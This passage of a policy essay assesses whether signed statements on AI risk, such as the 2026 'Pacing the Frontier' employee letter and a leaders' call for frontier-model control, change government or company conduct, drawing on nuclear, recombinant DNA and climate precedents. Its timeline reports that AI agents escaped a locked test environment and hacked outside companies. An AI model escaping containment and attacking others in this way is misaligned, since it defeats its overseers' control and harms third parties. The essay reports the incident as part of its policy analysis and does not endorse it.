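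The nearest thing to a change in policy or conduct is a joint call that leaders published on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries, plus von der Leyen. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. The call does not prohibit anything or open negotiations. A day later the count had risen to 21 countries, but Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

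Three days after the leaders' call, the Red Lines organisers and a third group published a new statement. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) recalls the deadline and urges governments to open negotiations "now". The groups were still asking for the step their plan had scheduled for the end of the year.

Other news has been mixed. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for agreed red lines in early September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms, which resemble one of the organisers' example red lines. But the French Center for AI Safety, which helps to run the Red Lines campaign, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The organisers'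 examples also include a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control. On 21 November, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that negotiators in Geneva had failed to agree on firm rules and had given themselves two more years.

Two days after that, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would be due in late November 2027, almost eleven months after the Red Lines deadline. Even a missed deadline can be useful, because anyone can see that governments missed it, whereas nobody can tell as clearly whether they have failed to make something "a global priority".

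### A breakout and then a letter

*Pacing the Frontier* is the hardest case, because so much happened within a few months of it.

- On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. The Trump administration then began to act as a gatekeeper for new models.
- On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development.
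- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs.
- On 28 July 1,134 employees published their letter. Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped with the wording.
- On 9 September Jacob Coxon announced a resignation from Anthropic. Three days later Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and other developers backed it.
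- On 23 September company heads asked the UN to regulate AI. That week the United States and China also made a limited agreement on AI incidents.

The employees had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, but they got little support from Congress. Congressman Gottheimer endorsed the letter. In *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, however, Gold and Wu (2026) found no agreement in Congress about what to do, even after the company leaders spoke up in September. OpenAI supported bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that those talks would let the industry regulate itself.

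The White House came close to refusing. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes President Trump as rejecting any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The employees had hoped for a more supportive response, though both remarks could still be compatible with a small American-led effort.

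The effects of the breakout and the letter are difficult to separate because both gave politicians the same reason to worry within a single week. The breakout may also have led more people to sign, so it might be partly responsible for any effect the letter had. But the idea behind the letter predates the breakout. Nolan notes that Anthropic had argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI deliberately, and the employees used almost the same words. Someone was probably working on the letter before OpenAI disclosed anything, since it is hard to draft a text with people at rival companies and collect more than a thousand names in seven days.

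One way to tell the two influences apart is to look at exactly what governments did. A frightening breakout should lead to demands for better testing and accident reporting, while a letter about pacing should lead to work on ways to slow AI down. By this test, the breakout mattered more. The American and Chinese agreement concerns incidents, and in their call of 21 September the leaders ask mainly for testing, outside evaluation and shared incident reports. They also mention systems that circumvented safeguards before they mention warnings from "leading scientists and executives". Only their proposal to convene states at agreed capability thresholds looks much like a tool for pacing.

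The wording of the leaders' call suggests that the letter had an influence too. Each text has a sentence that begins with realizing AI's potential. The employees went on to say that "industry, government, and society at large may need the option to buy time", and the leaders that "industry, governments and society must act now". Both texts then mention addressing risks and strengthening oversight. Whoever drafted the leaders' call very probably worked from the letter, but left out the option to buy time, which was the employees' main point.

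The letter may have influenced the companies more than governments. Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, and a chief executive can more easily call for a slowdown after chief scientists at rival companies have signed something similar. This is the common knowledge effect that John Schulman had hoped for. However, Coxon resigned three days before the essay appeared, and TechRadar presented the chief executives' calls as following from that resignation. Amodei had also signed the letter, so the letter and the essay may both reflect an opinion he already held.

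As for conduct, Altman said OpenAI paused its own model training in July because of the breach, and he didn't credit a letter. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026), published four months earlier, had argued that rapid progress on global rules might become politically possible only in a crisis. The summer's events fit that view fairly well, though a crisis doesn't supply a proposal. If governments act only when they have both a scare and a ready proposal, then both were necessary, and it makes no sense to divide the credit between them by percentage.

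Historians of biotechnology have a similar problem with 2014, when news of laboratory accidents came shortly before both the Cambridge Working Group's statement and the US funding halt.

### Nuclear testing and recombinant DNA

Linus Pauling's petition to the UN called for an agreement to stop nuclear tests, and three governments signed a partial agreement about five and a half years after he delivered it. When Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1963, the committee's chairman, Gunnar Jahn, asked whether anyone believed the treaty would have come about when it did without scientists who tirelessly warned about testing. In *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), the historian Lawrence Wittner similarly credits a worldwide movement that included Pauling's petition. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) puts much more weight on great-power politics, above all the wish to keep West Germany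 from getting nuclear weapons.

Both explanations could be right, since public fear of fallout can explain why leaders wanted a treaty, and diplomacy can explain why they got this one in 1963. President John F. Kennedy's televised address on the treaty suggests that public fear mattered. He spoke of children with leukaemia and of the malformation of even one baby, which is close to the argument in Pauling's petition. But he didn't cite the petition, and Americans had been hearing about fallout for nine years, since an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The treaty left underground testing legal, so the tests that Pauling wanted to stop continued for decades.

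The evidence that a statement changed what people did is strongest for the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA. Scientists deferred the two types of experiment it named, and that October the National Institutes of Health set up the advisory committee Berg and his colleagues had suggested. In 1976 the agency issued safety guidelines, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. There was little other pressure for these changes, because no accident had happened and few people outside the field had heard of the technique.

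| Statement | Could signatories do it themselves? | Was it specific? | Could others check? | Did a funder or state enforce it? | How many rivals had to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard petition, 1945 | No | Yes | Yes, but only afterwards | No | None, since one government decided |
| Pauling petition, 1958 | No | Yes | Yes in the atmosphere, with difficulty underground | Three states, by a partial treaty in 1963 | Three nuclear powers |
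| Berg letter, 1974 | Yes | Yes, for two types of experiment | Partly, by colleagues | Yes, through grants from 1976 | The few laboratories with the technique |
| Pause letter, 2023 | A few could | Fairly | Hardly, without access to training runs | No | A handful of companies |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Partly | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Red Lines call, 2025 | No | The deadline was, the red lines were not | Yes for the deadline | Not yet | The US and China, and probably many others |
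| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | No, though some could slow their own work | Partly | Partly | No | The US first, then other countries and companies |

Berg's letter is the only one in the table with a plain yes in the first column, and most of the others depended on persuading a government. Seven cases are too few to show which column matters most. Better wording wouldn't have changed every outcome, since Szilard's request was already very specific. But the table does suggest a reason to be careful with the popular comparison between AI and recombinant DNA. Molecular biologists who waited a few months lost some time in a race for publications, while an AI company that waited alone could lose customers, investors and staff. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating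 the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

Historians also disagree about whether the recombinant DNA episode was a success. Berg argued in a 2008 essay in Nature that scientists had won the public's trust by being open about the risks, and that the research then went ahead safely. Critics reply that the scientists won mainly the right to keep making the decisions. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. He said they were making public policy and "making it in private". Sheldon Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) and Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) develop this criticism, and Hurlbut has done so more recently.

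The criticism is fair, because the Asilomar organisers kept the guest list and the agenda narrow. But the letter still worked, partly because the people who signed it had the power to stop the work themselves, which is also what bothered Kennedy. A similar worry applies to AI company employees who offer to help design the rules for their own industry.

### Does the public change its mind?

Signed statements might also work slowly, by persuading voters. The best experiments on expert agreement concern climate change. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed some of their 10,527 participants a message that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The participants' estimates of scientific agreement rose by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about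 the 68th percentile. Their own beliefs about climate change rose by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and the message did not directly increase their support for public action. Adding that scientists agree climate change is a crisis made no further difference.

So people readily learn what experts think but mostly keep their own opinions. An AI statement could easily have a smaller effect, because its organiser can't honestly claim that 97% of the field agrees.

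*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2017) reports another experiment, which tested the effect of a signed list. Of about 2,000 American participants, one group saw the website of the Oregon petition, which claims that more than 31,000 scientists reject the case for human-caused warming. That group's average estimate of the share of climate scientists who accept human-caused warming fell by 9 percentage points. In another group, a chart of the 97% consensus figure raised the estimate by about 20 points. People who saw the chart and then the petition gave almost the same estimate as they had at the start.

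This is a large effect, given that the list doesn't show how many scientists declined to sign and most of its signatories had no background in climate science. When the researchers explained such flaws before showing the petition, participants kept about 13 of the 20 points. Readers evidently treat a long list of signatures as a poll, but many stop once they are told its flaws.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most relevant experiments on AI, three preregistered studies with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried people more to begin with. For the public, this is good evidence against one of Emily Bender's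 objections to talk of extinction, that it distracts from present harms. The objection could still be right about politicians, because legislatures, unlike survey respondents, have to divide limited time between issues.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect of headlines but not of signatures. The audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk became somewhat more worried, but they heard a whole talk rather than a short statement, and there was no comparison group. A direct test would show all participants the 22-word sentence, show a random half the signatories' names as well, and question both halves again a month later. If the names made no difference by then, organisers could spend less time collecting them, or at least stop justifying the effort by its effect on the public.

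### What repeated warnings may cost

A warning can damage its signers' credibility if the harm it describes doesn't occur. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA, and by the late 1970s many biologists thought they had exaggerated the danger. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it. The letter had also helped to alarm people outside the field. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA work for several months in 1976, and scientists then had to lobby Congress against strict new laws. But the public kept listening to biologists, perhaps because Berg and his colleagues had described the risk as potential and later relaxed the rules publicly.

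There is firmer evidence of harm from false alarms about tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American areas with different false alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed an estimated 12 to 29% more people. The comparison with AI is loose, because people find out within an hour whether a tornado has come. The extinction statement has no date, so nobody can show that it was wrong, which protects its signatories more than it informs other people. The pause letter is easier to challenge, because critics can point out that developers have trained far more powerful models than GPT-4 without ending civilisation. However, its signatories had warned of a risk and had not predicted a catastrophe within three years.

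People may also grow tired of letters. In 2026 alone, the economists' statement and *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, the Red Lines organisers' new text in September, and *The MisAnthropic Statement* in November, along with several others. In October, The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists* (2026) reported another, which called for a global oversight body. Hinton and Bengio have now signed so many statements that another signature from either is barely newsworthy.

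There is little sign so far that governments have stopped paying attention. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's main debate in September, up from 5 speeches four years earlier. But this attention does not mean that governments agree with the appeals, and some officials have begun to use the appeals against the people making them. Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reported the remark and observed that nobody seemed willing to slow down.

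After four days, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed the Red Lines organisers' September statement, whereas more than 300 people have signed their original call. People may be tired of signing, or the organisers may have been in a hurry, since they published the statement in the middle of the General Assembly. Better evidence comes from the climate experiment, in which Večkalov and colleagues found that the message about scientific agreement worked best on people who had not heard it before. So a tenth letter with the same names and the same warning will probably persuade fewer people than the first. A new group of signatories or a checkable promise would at least give readers new information.
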